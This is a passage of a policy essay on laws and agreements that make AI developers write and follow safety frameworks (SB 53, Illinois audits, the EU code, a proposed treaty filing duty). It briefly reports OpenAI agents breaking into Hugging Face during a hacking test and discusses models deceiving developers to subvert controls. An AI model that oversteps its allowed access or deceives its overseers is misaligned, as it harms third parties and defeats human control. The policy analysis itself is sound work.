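Each year a large developer must hire an auditor with access to technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither may hold a financial interest in the other, and the payment may not depend on the findings. The developer must give the auditor access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published documents. The auditor then reports whether the developer has "substantially complied", describes any material departures and assesses the developer's internal controls. The developer has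 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

Under the Illinois statute, the auditor assesses whether a developer has complied with the legal requirements, which include following its framework, but not whether the framework is any good. The Paris system's technical experts work under a similar limit, since they check reports but may not call a pledge inadequate. Illinois auditors can look inside the organisation in a way that climate reviewers cannot, but a developer with an undemanding framework should still pass. Readers may therefore mistake a clean audit for a certificate of safety.

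The developer chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who wants next year's contract has some reason to be lenient. Public companies hire their financial auditors in the same way, but those auditors work to detailed accounting standards. Illinois's law refers to "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but there is little settled practice for auditing frontier AI safety. The developer may also restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read documents on its premises.

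The Daily Herald, an Illinois newspaper, reports that lawmakers amended the bill after concerns from Senate Republicans, the group Secure AI, Anthropic and the state's emergency management agency. The amendments clarified who may audit, what the audit covers and how to protect proprietary information. Lawmakers also moved the start date from 2027 to 2028 and made clear that the law gives private citizens no right to sue.

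Until the audits begin, the authorities will depend heavily on employees to find out whether a company follows its framework. California and Illinois both require an anonymous internal reporting channel, monthly updates to the employee who made the report and quarterly reports to directors, although the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine cites these as ways Illinois goes further than California. In both states, employees responsible for managing safety incidents can also report a violation to the Attorney General, and the company may not retaliate. New York's act has no such protection.

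### The European code

EU law imposes substantive duties on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. They must assess and mitigate that risk, report serious incidents and keep the models secure, as activeMind.legal's *Article 55* sets out. Under the same article, they may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until the EU has a formal technical standard. Companies that sign the code promise to write a safety framework, follow it and keep it up to date.

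The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) specifies much more of a framework's content than the American statutes do. A framework must define tiers of risk, justify the criteria by which the company decides that a risk is acceptable, and describe the safeguards needed at each tier. It must also estimate when the company will build a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. Signatories must consider at least four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. If a company judges the risk of a model unacceptable, it must add safeguards and assess the model again.

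The company still decides what is acceptable, but the code requires its framework to be at least "state-of-the-art". This standard compares a company with its competitors, whereas the Paris Agreement's expectation of progression compares a state with its own past. When one developer adopts a better method of testing, the others may therefore have to catch up. But if the leading companies all loosened a practice together, it would be harder to show that any of them had fallen behind.

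A signatory must assess whether its framework is adequate and whether it has followed it at least once a year, and sooner after certain serious incidents or near misses. It must record any departures and the reasons for them. The AI Office gets access to the unredacted framework and each update within five business days. American developers may redact the version they publish, for example to protect trade secrets, and need only keep the full text for five years.

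Signing the code is optional. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission) lists 21 companies that signed all of it, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and one, xAI, that signed only the safety chapter. Meta declined, citing concerns that the code could harm innovation in Europe, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). Signatories may withdraw at any time, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

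Meta is still bound by the AI Act even though it refused to sign the code. It has to demonstrate compliance in some other way, without the convenience of a method the Commission has already accepted. For the companies that did sign, adherence to the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the law. The Act's obligations apply whether or not a company signs the voluntary code, which may help to explain why so many signed.

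The Commission has been able to enforce the duties only since 2 August 2026. It can request information, demand access to models and order recalls, although models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The enforcement record is too short to judge, and it may remain hard to see because EU law protects the confidentiality of what companies send to the AI Office under the code.

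### Self-written rules under pressure in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The pledge had been part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety framework it first published in 2023. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

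California's SB 53 did not prevent Anthropic from changing the pause pledge in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic had published a separate document to comply with the law in December 2025 and kept the policy as a voluntary one, so the act's duty to comply probably never covered the pledge. Even if the policy had been Anthropic's framework under the act, the company would only have had to publish the new version and justify it. Developers can choose what their frameworks contain and which promises to make in other documents.

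The company dropped the pledge less than two months after the act took effect, which fits the prediction that a duty to comply leads companies to promise less. This is weak evidence, though, because competition is enough to explain the change, and if the act did not cover the pledge, the company had little legal reason to delete it.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, has accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by failing to follow its own safety framework. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and as a precaution treated it as "High" in cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project alleged that the framework then required safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, and that OpenAI released the model without them. OpenAI denied any breach. It argued that those safeguards were necessary only when a model combined high cyber capability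 with the ability to act autonomously over long periods, and it did not think GPT-5.3-Codex had that ability. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

This remains an allegation, and a campaign group can't bring a case under the act. But because SB 53 requires developers to follow their frameworks, the dispute was about whether OpenAI had broken the law, rather than only whether it had kept its word. The answer depended on what a sentence in the company's own document meant, and the act has no rule on how to read such a sentence. Courts often read an unclear contract against the party that drafted it. If they did the same with safety frameworks, developers would have less reason to draft vaguely. If they deferred to the developer's own interpretation, a developer could usually find a reading that it had obeyed.

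In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking ability. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported the following month that OpenAI would revise its framework. The break-in prompted the revision before a yearly review would have taken place.

The state laws might not require a developer to report a break-in like this one. California, New York and Illinois use the same definition of a "critical safety incident", which covers theft of a model or loss of control that causes death or injury, harm on a catastrophic scale, and a model that deceives its developer in order to subvert its controls. A break-in that injures nobody would probably count only if it involved such deception, and if the deception showed a materially higher catastrophic risk and happened outside an evaluation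 "designed to elicit this behavior". The agents were in an evaluation, but it tested hacking rather than deception, so lawyers could argue either way about the last condition. The European code suits such a case better, because a near miss that points to an unacceptable risk obliges the company to reassess its framework.

If a government copied the American definition into a national AI policy, a serious incident at one of its own companies might fall outside that definition. A duty to comply with the policy would not solve this problem.

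### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, although Trump called it "morally binding".

The accord's signatories promise to appoint outside auditors well before Illinois requires them, but no official can fine a company under the accord for failing to do so. Meta refused the European code but signed the accord, possibly because the accord has no legal consequences. Similarly, states that would not accept Kyoto's targets made pledges at Copenhagen. But Meta may also have signed because an invitation from the president is hard to decline, or because the accord asks for much less detail than the code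 does.

California forbids frontier developers to make materially misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, which might give the accord a little legal force. A company that falsely claimed in public to have an independent safety auditor could violate that rule. The rule would also cover false claims about a voluntary framework, so it may reach further than the duty to comply.

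### Whether developers should write their own rules

Defenders of these laws argue that developers understand their models better than any legislature does, and that a test prescribed by statute in 2025 could be obsolete by 2027. A law that requires a framework can keep up because the developer has to review the framework every year. Newsom described SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, and New York and Illinois have since adopted California's ten topics almost word for word, which makes companies easier to compare.

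Critics of self-written rules answer that comparing frameworks is useful only if someone acts on the differences. A journalist can find out that one developer tests for a risk and another does not, but the Attorney General can't sue a developer over a test that its framework never promised. This is probably the hardest objection to meet, because the developer that writes the most careful framework carries the largest legal risk.

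When developers write their own safety frameworks, they can write weak ones. The European code partly addresses this problem by setting an outside standard, and New York could partly address it by insisting on detail. California and Illinois have neither remedy, so their laws are well designed to catch a company that lies about its safety practices or quietly drops them, but not one whose practices were poor from the start.

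Researchers could test how much the duty to comply reduces the precision of safety frameworks. They could count the sentences that commit each developer to a definite step in its frameworks from before and after January 2026, and do the same for any voluntary policy it keeps alongside them. If definite commitments moved from the legally required framework to the voluntary policy, the law would have pushed them into a document where they can't be enforced under it. Researchers could repeat the comparison in Illinois, where companies will know from 2028 that an auditor will read the whole framework.

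### Why companies may be a poor guide to states

A law can make a company follow its own safety framework because the state can sue the company if it doesn't, but no official has that power over a government. National courts can sometimes hold a government to its climate commitments, though claimants have mostly needed a domestic statute or a constitutional right to win.

It is also harder for a company to escape these laws than for a country to leave the Paris Agreement. A developer would have to give up its users in California, New York and Illinois to escape all three American laws, while a country can leave the agreement by giving notice, as the United States has done twice. A company can withdraw from the European code, but the AI Act still applies to it.

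A developer's framework describes what its own staff will do, so the company can usually keep its promises if it wants to. A government's policy on frontier AI would mostly describe what it will make other people do, and some of that would need a vote in parliament. A minister legally bound to follow every line of such a policy would therefore promise even less than a company lawyer would. Most of the covered developers also had frameworks before any law required them, so the laws have mainly made an existing practice compulsory, whereas many governments would have no policy to start from.

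For these reasons, the failures of the state laws are more informative for a treaty than their successes. If developers' promises become vague even under the threat of fines and audits, governments that face neither are unlikely to do better. If the developers' frameworks turn out precise and strict, the reason may be enforcement by the Attorney General, which governments under a treaty would not face.

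Some of the drafting in these laws would carry over easily to a treaty. The rule that whoever writes a commitment must publish and explain each material change to it is useful even without a court or fine to enforce it. If the Paris Agreement had contained such a rule, Brazil would have had to explain in 2020 why the same percentage cut now allowed a third more emissions.

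## A treaty duty to file a national frontier-AI policy

No treaty yet requires a state to write a national frontier-AI policy, but the several AI texts that governments have signed give some idea of which parts of such a duty they might accept.

### What governments have already signed

The only treaty among these texts is a framework convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation of 46 states, opened it for signature in September 2024. A party must apply the convention to its public authorities and to companies acting for them. It must also address the risks from other companies' AI activities, either by applying the convention's principles to them or by taking "other appropriate measures". It must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and may amend the declaration at any time.

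The convention therefore already has a hybrid design on a small scale, since a state must make a declaration but chooses what goes in it. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* reproduces three declarations. Norway applies the principles to companies, and the European Union does so through its AI Act. Ukraine declared that it would take "other appropriate measures" and named none. Ukraine was at war and can still amend its declaration, but a state can evidently satisfy a duty to declare by copying out the option it prefers.

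Under Article 24, each party must also report on what it has done, within two years of joining and periodically after that. A committee of PACE, the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, regretted that the draft did not cover companies and public bodies equally. It expected the reporting duty, peer pressure and later interpretation to bring improvements over time.

The convention leaves out much of what a frontier-AI policy would have to cover. National defence is outside its scope, and a party need not apply it to activities that protect national security. Frontier models can be dangerous before release, but the convention also excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

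By late October 2026 the convention had 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan, but only the EU had ratified it. It needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from members of the Council of Europe. All 27 EU states are members, but the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026) provides that only the Union should join, at least for now. The three must therefore come from the Council of Europe's other members, 15 of which have signed. The decision also provides that the EU will carry out the convention only through the AI Act and other EU law, so ratifying required little of it.

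The Hungarian business site Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) explains the delay by citing Mujib Jimoh, an international lawyer who calls the convention "expressive hard law". A government improves its reputation by signing, before the treaty's institutions have begun work. Ratifying takes parliamentary time and would create a conference of the parties to interpret the text. The International Court of Justice has since used conference decisions to interpret the Paris Agreement more strictly, which gives governments another reason to hesitate.

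The other texts date from the autumn of 2026, and none of them is a treaty.

| Text | United States | China | Britain | France | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention, September 2024 | Signed only | No | Signed only | Through the EU | Ratified |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, 21 September 2026 | No | No | No | No | The Commission's president endorsed it |
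| Paris call for AI safety and security, 9 November 2026 | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| San Francisco Declaration, 15 November 2026 | Yes | No | Yes | No | Expected to sign |
| US–China dialogue, September 2026 | Yes | Yes | – | – | – |

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched the Call for Control, and 22 leaders endorsed it. According to the Hindustan Times (2026), they want developers to test models before deployment and give independent evaluators access, and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore an institution that could set standards and bring governments together when AI systems cross defined capability thresholds, but they did not specify those thresholds.

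BetaKit reports that Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed the Paris call, along with ten AI companies including Anthropic, Mistral and OpenAI. Global News also lists Japan as a signatory, but Japan probably only took part in the meeting. The signatories agreed to work on a public repository of risk assessments in a standard format, which would make models easier to compare. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that the French presidency gave no timetable or sanctions, and that Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that states could monitor models in different ways. Her point is roughly the argument for letting each state write its own policy.

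US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also took part in that meeting, according to Arab48's *مخاوف من فقدان السيطرة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026), but the United States did not sign. Six days later, it signed the San Francisco Declaration with nine partners, including Britain, India, Israel, Japan and South Korea. The declaration concerns the security of supply chains, such as chips, ports and energy, and does not require signatories to file a safety policy. The State Department's announcement, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), proposes five working groups, including one on "SI security and resilience". ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI.) Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign next, according to News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026).

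The only entry in the table that includes both the United States and China is their bilateral dialogue. Trump and Xi set it up at their Washington summit in September to discuss AI's risks and benefits, and agreed to create a channel for AI incidents (The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026)). In mid-November the mechanism for notifying each other was still not working (VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026)). When the two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed, according to Bessent, that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). Both sides also promised more cooperation on AI, according to the Chinese account, but they announced no major breakthrough (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump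 as China’s best option to contain chip row*).

Michael Kratsios, the US president's science and technology adviser, told the UN Security Council in September that the United States rejected any centralised international control of AI, according to *AI global governance needs China to sign on*, an opinion article in The Indian Express by an Indian technology adviser. A duty to file a policy would not centralise control, because the secretariat would only keep a list and each government would still regulate its own companies as it liked. But the Paris Agreement does not centralise control either, and the United States has left it twice. An American government could call a filing duty a first step towards control even if the text gave nobody power over models.

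### Proposals that borrow from Paris, and writers who reject it

Ana Palacio, a former Spanish foreign minister, proposes an "AI Paris Agreement" in *AI needs its own Paris Agreement*, published in Pearls and Irritations. She values the climate treaty because states make voluntary commitments, update them regularly and put pressure on one another. She takes from nuclear non-proliferation the lesson that governments that don't trust each other need testing, limits and verification. Her agreement would include common definitions of frontier models, thresholds for closer scrutiny, mandatory incident reports, protection of model weights (the files that contain a trained model) and independent testing of dangerous systems. Technical bodies would review these elements, and political bodies could impose consequences on those who ignored their commitments.

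Most of this goes well beyond Paris, which has no such consequences. Palacio also describes the Paris commitments as voluntary and doesn't mention the binding duties to file and update them, which a duty to file a national AI policy would copy most directly. Her proposal is closer to a set of common rules plus some self-set commitments, and the flexibility of those commitments would not reassure governments unwilling to sign the common rules.

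The Harvard International Review essay is more cautious about who would join. Some scholars it cites think China stayed out of the Council of Europe convention to keep its distance from Western rule-making and to become a rule-maker itself. The essay also warns of a repeat of Kyoto, with the largest contributors to the risk outside the treaty. A filing duty would make joining easier, but it wouldn't satisfy a government that objects to who wrote the treaty.

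Perlo (2025), in *After Paris*, rejects the climate negotiations altogether as a model for AI. Governments needed 21 years of climate conferences to reach what he calls a "meager pact", whose core provisions are non-binding, and he argues that AI is developing too fast for so long a process. He wants governments to start on binding, enforceable agreements now and to have draft text ready for when severe risks become concrete.

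Perlo complains that the Paris route is slow and that its result is weak, but these problems call for different remedies. The Paris Agreement came into force less than eleven months after its adoption, while the Kyoto Protocol, with its binding targets, took more than seven years. Weaker content may well explain some of that speed, but it doesn't guarantee it. The Council of Europe convention leaves states plenty of choice and is still not in force after two years. Perlo's suggestion to draft early is useful whichever kind of treaty governments prefer.

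The Indian Express writer draws a similar lesson from cyber security. A UN expert group first met in 2004 and agreed on eleven voluntary norms in 2015, but the system is still non-binding. He would rather have several layers than one treaty: binding national law where frontier laboratories operate, agreed capability thresholds that trigger tests, incident reporting, a scientific panel, and inspection of the most capable systems. He thinks even unenforced norms are worth having, because they get governments used to consulting each other.

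By his count, only the United States and China have genuine frontier capability, so if every other state filed a policy, most frontier development would still be uncovered. Trump said after the September summit that "when you're leading, you don't open it up" (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*), and a government that thinks so will keep the most informative parts of its policy out of a public register. Without a shared target like 1.5°C, nobody can add up the policies and work out how far they fall short.

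### The duty in five clauses

A treaty could create the duty in five short articles, adapted from the Paris Agreement with changes where its record shows a weakness.

> **Article 1 (filing).** Each Party shall prepare, publish and maintain a national frontier-AI policy. It shall communicate its first policy within six months of joining.

"Shall" makes this an obligation of result, and "each Party" avoids the dispute over the plural "Parties" in Article 4.2 of the Paris Agreement.

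> **Article 2 (minimum contents).** Each policy shall state which AI systems it covers, which severe risks it addresses, which public authority is responsible, what that authority will do if testing finds a dangerous capability, and how it will learn of serious incidents.

Article 2 leaves out the Paris Rulebook's words "as applicable", because even a state with no AI developer can answer all five headings in a few lines.

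> **Article 3 (updating).** Each Party shall communicate a new policy every year. Each new policy should go further than the last. A Party that removes or weakens a measure shall identify the change and give its reasons.

The middle sentence uses "should" because the International Court read "will" in the Paris Agreement as prescriptive but did not extend that reading to "should". A stricter verb might lead cautious governments to start with an easy policy so that they have room to improve it. The last sentence is based on state laws that require AI developers to publish and justify changes to their safety frameworks, and anyone can check compliance with it by comparing two texts.

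> **Article 4 (reporting).** Each Party shall pursue the measures in its policy, and shall report every year on which of them it has carried out.

The duty to pursue measures is an obligation of conduct. The United States accepted the verb "pursue" at Paris in place of "implement". The duty to report is again an obligation of result.

> **Article 5 (missing policies).** If a policy or report is late, the Secretariat shall write to the Party within two weeks. If the document is still missing sixty days later, the Secretariat shall publish the Party's name and any explanation it has given.

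Here "shall" applies to officials. An automatic rule avoids the argument over naming silent states that divided the Paris compliance committee, and also covers governments that reply to letters but file nothing. It would sometimes name a country that is at war or collapsing, so the explanation appears beside the name.

### A policy that complies and says almost nothing

Merovia is an invented state with one large AI developer. It joins the treaty and files this policy a week early:

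> *Systems covered:* the most advanced AI systems, as determined by the Ministry of Technology.
> *Risks addressed:* misuse, accidents and loss of control.
> *Responsible authority:* the Ministry of Technology.
> *Response to dangerous capabilities:* the Ministry will consult the developer and take the steps it considers appropriate.
> *Serious incidents:* the Ministry maintains an open dialogue with industry.

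Merovia has complied with Article 1, and with Article 2 because it has an answer under every heading. Article 5 does not apply, because nothing is missing. Article 4 requires Merovia to pursue its measures, but it has almost none to pursue, and next year it can report that the dialogue continues. Article 3 then only recommends a stronger policy. If Merovia ended the dialogue, it would have to explain why, but it has hardly any other measures to weaken.

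One more sentence in Article 2 would catch it:

> Each answer shall be precise enough for another Party to check. Where a Party has no measure, it shall state that it has none.

Three of Merovia's five answers now fail. Another government can't tell which systems are covered unless the Ministry publishes its decisions. "Such steps as it considers appropriate" allows taking no steps, and no outsider could establish that an "open dialogue" had stopped. Merovia has to rewrite these answers. It could say, for example, that a developer must notify the Ministry within three days if a model breaks into someone else's computers, or that it has no rule on incidents. The Irish Supreme Court applied a similar standard to the government's climate plan. Ukraine's declaration under the Council of Europe convention would also fail.

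Officials would have to judge whether a reader could check each answer, and Article 5 should treat an answer that fails this test as missing. This gives the officials a little power over content, which some governments would resist. But that is all they would judge, so a policy with plainly inadequate measures could still pass.

Merovia may well prefer to write "none", because it must pursue and report on any precise measure it lists, while admitting that it has no measure creates no further duty. A state that does not intend to act would therefore comply most safely by saying so publicly. The filing would still be useful, since Merovia's opposition and press could quote the minister's own words the next time its developer had an accident. To require Merovia to act, the treaty would need to set a binding minimum.

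### How fast the policies would go out of date

Researchers often measure progress in AI by the length of task that a model can complete half the time, where length means the time a skilled person would need. If that length doubles every four months, it doubles three times in a one-year policy cycle and fifteen times in a five-year cycle like the Paris Agreement's. If models can manage one-hour tasks when a state files its policy, their successors would manage eight-hour tasks a year later and 32,768-hour tasks, about sixteen years of full-time work, after five years. The five-year figure is not a forecast, but it illustrates how little a policy written at the start could anticipate.

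Four months is close to recent measurements. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, put the doubling time at 89 days since 2024 and 196 days since 2019 in *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026). The UK AI Security Institute put it at 4.2 months in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), using a stricter measure that counts tasks models complete 80 per cent of the time.

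| Doubling time | Doublings in five years | Doublings in one year | Growth in task length in one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days (METR, since 2024) | 20.5 | 4.1 | 17-fold |
| 4 months | 15 | 3 | 8-fold |
| 4.2 months (UK AI Security Institute) | 14.3 | 2.9 | 7-fold |
| 196 days (METR, since 2019) | 9.3 | 1.9 | 4-fold |

The 89-day figure may be slightly too short, because METR later corrected its method and lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. The present rate is also uncertain, because METR regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks, and the best models have reached that point. Even at the slowest rate in the table, a five-year cycle is far too long. However, models that can complete longer tasks are not necessarily more dangerous, and some parts of a policy, such as which ministry is responsible, would hardly go out of date.

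Lateness makes the problem worse. Most parties filed their latest climate pledges more than five months late, which is longer than one doubling at the four-month rate. Negotiation and ratification also take time. Getting from Durban to the Paris Agreement took four years, or twelve doublings, and the Council of Europe convention has been waiting for ratifications for six doublings. A definition of "frontier system" in the treaty's main text could be obsolete before the treaty took effect, so drafters would do better to put definitions in an annex that the parties can amend by decision.

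An annual date would still miss sudden changes. The Call for Control's idea of convening governments when AI systems cross a capability threshold suggests a way to add an event-triggered update to Article 3:

> Within sixty days of a triggering event, each Party concerned shall communicate either an amended policy or a statement that it has reconsidered its policy and is keeping it.

The choice of event that triggers an update matters more than the number of days allowed for filing it. If every new model release counted, ministries would be filing all year and would soon submit the same text each time. A capability threshold is closer to what governments care about, but a government could avoid updating by not testing for it. The treaty could therefore count a published result from any party's testing institute, wherever the developer is based. Any threshold would also need revising as models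 became too capable for the test to measure, as is now happening with METR's test.

Serious incidents are probably the better trigger. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the victim was another company, which could report the break-in regardless of what the developer or its government said. The definition of a serious incident would have to include break-ins that injure nobody, since the American state laws may not. A notice through the planned US–China channel would not be enough on its own, because no other government would have to be told.

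Few cabinets could rewrite a whole policy in sixty days, which is half the four-month doubling time, but many could decide whether to keep it, and the treaty would at least put that decision on record soon after the incident. The annual deadline could then fall a month or two before the parties' yearly meeting, since governments have filed climate and biodiversity plans mostly shortly before a summit that would use them.

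## Adding a small set of binding rules beneath self-set pledges

A government can satisfy even a well-drafted filing duty by writing "none" under every heading. With a binding floor, that would no longer be enough. The treaty would set a few substantive rules for every party, and each party would still write its own policy on everything else. Merovia could still choose whether to license its AI developer, for example, but it could no longer let the developer keep a dangerous accident secret.

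The Minamata Convention and Resolution 1540 also combine binding rules with plans that states write themselves, though it is unclear from their record whether the rules improve the plans. Drafters can set binding minimum rules in at least four ways, and the choice affects how easily a reluctant state can avoid them.

| Source of the floor | What a state must do | When the duty begins | How a state could avoid it |
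|---|---|---|---|
| The treaty itself | Obey the rules in the text | When the treaty takes effect for that state | Stay out of the treaty |
| A later protocol | Obey the protocol, if it joins | After a second round of negotiation and ratification | Join the treaty but not the protocol |
| A default rule | Apply a ready-made policy until it files its own | When the filing deadline passes | File any policy, however weak |
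| A collective target with a gap-closing procedure | Help to make up a shortfall in the total | When reviewers find that the pledges fall short | Argue that other states should fill the gap |

Villalobos and Maas, in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, recommend putting binding minimum rules in the treaty itself wherever governments already agree. They study framework conventions, which begin with general duties and leave the details to later agreements called protocols. For AI, they propose a mixed version that sets precise obligations on some subjects from the start. The Basel Convention on hazardous waste did this by setting detailed rules on transporting waste and leaving liability to a protocol.

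States can join a convention more easily if the binding rules are left to later protocols, but those rules may then take years to arrive. The Kyoto Protocol took effect eleven years after the climate convention, and the first protocol to the biodiversity convention took effect ten years after its parent. The Montreal Protocol was an exception, taking effect within four months of the ozone convention. Villalobos and Maas suggest naming the protocols in the convention and setting dates for negotiating them. That would probably help, but a duty to negotiate is an obligation of conduct, so states can fulfill it for years without agreeing on anything.

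A default rule needs only one sentence:

> A Party with no policy on file sixty days after the deadline shall apply the model policy in the Annex until it communicates its own.

The default would help a ministry that lacks the staff to write its own policy, because it could adopt the model. It would have little effect on a government that ignores letters from a compliance committee, and none on Merovia, which files early. Drafters could extend the default to every heading that a state answers with "none". Merovia would then have to write a specific rule of its own to replace the model rule, though its rule might be weaker.

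### How the European Union closes a gap

The European Union already uses a collective target for renewable energy. *Regulation (EU) 2018/1999 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018), known as the Governance Regulation, requires every member state to write a national energy and climate plan. Each state chooses its own contribution to the Union's target. The target binds the Union as a whole, so a state may choose a low figure as long as the total is high enough.

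The European Commission reads the plans in draft. If the contributions add up to too little renewable energy, it must recommend that the states it considers too cautious do more. It compares contributions using a formula and takes national circumstances into account. If a state has sent no draft, the Commission assumes a contribution for it, based on the state's 2020 target, computer modelling and the same formula. This is close to a default rule, except that the Commission uses the assumed figure only to measure any shortfall in the total, and the state has no duty to meet it.

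If the final plans still fall short, the Commission must propose measures for the whole Union and use its own powers. The rules also set checkpoints. The original target was to raise the renewable share from 20 per cent in 2020 to 32 per cent in 2030. The Union was to achieve 18 per cent of that increase by 2022 (a share of 22.2 per cent), 43 per cent by 2025 (25.2 per cent) and 65 per cent by 2027 (27.8 per cent).

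When the Union misses a checkpoint, each state that is behind its own reference point has a year to put extra measures in place. It can build more renewable capacity at home, raise the renewable share in heating or transport, or pay into a fund that supports the cheapest projects in the Union. A state that pays receives credit for part of the energy those projects produce. When the Union as a whole is on course, a state that is behind only has to explain how it will catch up.

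The regulation also sets a floor for each state. Since 2021, no state's renewable share may drop below its binding target for 2020. A state whose 2020 target was 18 per cent may plan for 25 or 40 per cent in 2030, but it may not fall to 17. A state that drops below its floor has a year to cover the gap, and if it does so, it counts as having complied throughout. Governments had already accepted these figures under an earlier law, which probably made the floor easier to agree on.

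### What the latest plans add up to

Member states had to file updated plans by 30 June 2024. Ten months later, at the end of April 2025, 24 of the 27 (89 per cent) had done so, according to the European Commission's *EU-wide assessment of the final updated national energy and climate plans* (2025). Belgium, Estonia and Poland had not. The Paris parties had not reached that share twenty months after their deadline, though the Commission can take a government to the Union's court, a power the Paris committee lacks.

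| Goal for 2030 | Target | What the plans would deliver | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net emissions, compared with 1990 | 55% lower | about 54% lower | about 1 point |
| Emissions from transport, buildings, farming, small industry and waste, compared with 2005 | 40% lower | about 38% lower | about 2 points |
| Renewable share of energy (32% in the original regulation) | 42.5% | about 41% | 1.5 points |
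| Cut in final energy consumption | 11.7% | 8.1% | 3.6 points |
| Extra carbon absorbed by land each year | 42 million tonnes | No improvement on current levels | 45 to 60 million tonnes |

The most useful comparison is between the drafts and the final plans. The shortfall in the second row was more than 6 points in the drafts, and the number of states expecting to meet their own targets in that row through policies alone rose from 8 in the drafts to 12 in the final plans. This is some evidence for reviewing drafts, whereas in the Paris system nobody comments on a pledge before a state files it. The evidence isn't strong, because governments may have been preparing the extra measures anyway and the Commission is judging a process that it runs.

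All these figures assume that governments carry out their plans in full. The European Commission says the 54 per cent also depends on Union-wide measures, such as the emissions trading system and carbon dioxide standards for vehicles, so binding common rules account for part of what looks like the sum of national plans. The May figures are not the latest, as the Commission published its *Assessment of progress towards the objectives of the Energy Union* in November 2025.

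An AI treaty could easily copy the draft stage. The rest depends on institutions that took decades to build, including an executive that can propose binding law, and on a quantity that officials can add up. Governments could invent one for AI, such as the share of the most powerful models that an independent body tests before release. But a single system could cause a catastrophic AI accident, and testing 95 per cent of models might not prevent it if the dangerous one was among the untested 5 per cent. Collective targets suit harms that accumulate with each tonne emitted.

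### Candidate floors for AI

The mildest candidate is a duty to report incidents. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, argue that people may respond only to evidence of concrete harm. They want companies to have to report the harm that AI causes, and citizens to be able to, because the reports could raise support for stricter measures. They present this as groundwork for a treaty, but a treaty could also make it the floor:

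> Whatever its policy provides, each Party shall require AI developers to report serious incidents to a public authority, and shall send each report to the Secretariat within seven days.

Under the rule, Merovia could no longer offer its "open dialogue with industry" as an answer. The rule would place little burden on governments, and they would learn from it only about things that had already gone wrong.

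Scholefield and colleagues mainly propose a conditional AI safety treaty. Developers could train models freely up to a certain amount of computation. Above it, government AI safety institutes or other public bodies would examine each model during development, with access to its inner workings. Accredited private firms could audit the developer's security and risk management. If the institutes judged a risk unacceptable, member governments would have to ensure that development paused. The treaty would ideally cover both military and civilian models, and they say it would need the United States and China to be effective.

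The proposal uses computation as the trigger because it tends to rise with a model's abilities, and outsiders can measure it and trace the chips that supply it. The institutes would set the exact figure.

The weakest part of the proposal is the judgment that triggers the pause. Tests of dangerous capabilities are immature, and the UK institute has said that such tests cannot yet certify a system as safe. Scholefield and colleagues also note that an institute may be able to run the most intrusive tests only on models from its own country, so American officials might decide whether an American company had to stop, and Chinese officials might decide for a Chinese one. The treaty would need a rule for cases where another party's institute disagrees.

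Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, go much further. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that AI could cause human extinction. They define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, and don't think developers are on track to make it safe before somebody builds it. They would ban training above 10²⁴ operations for as long as the danger lasts, potentially for decades. States could keep using the models they already have, including some that took more than that to train, such as DeepSeek-R1 at roughly 4 × 10²⁴.

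Other thresholds differ greatly. The proposals by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil and by Tolga Bilge, which are among those Scholefield and colleagues review, set thresholds far below those in existing laws.

| Training computation (operations) | Whose threshold | What applies above it |
|---|---|---|
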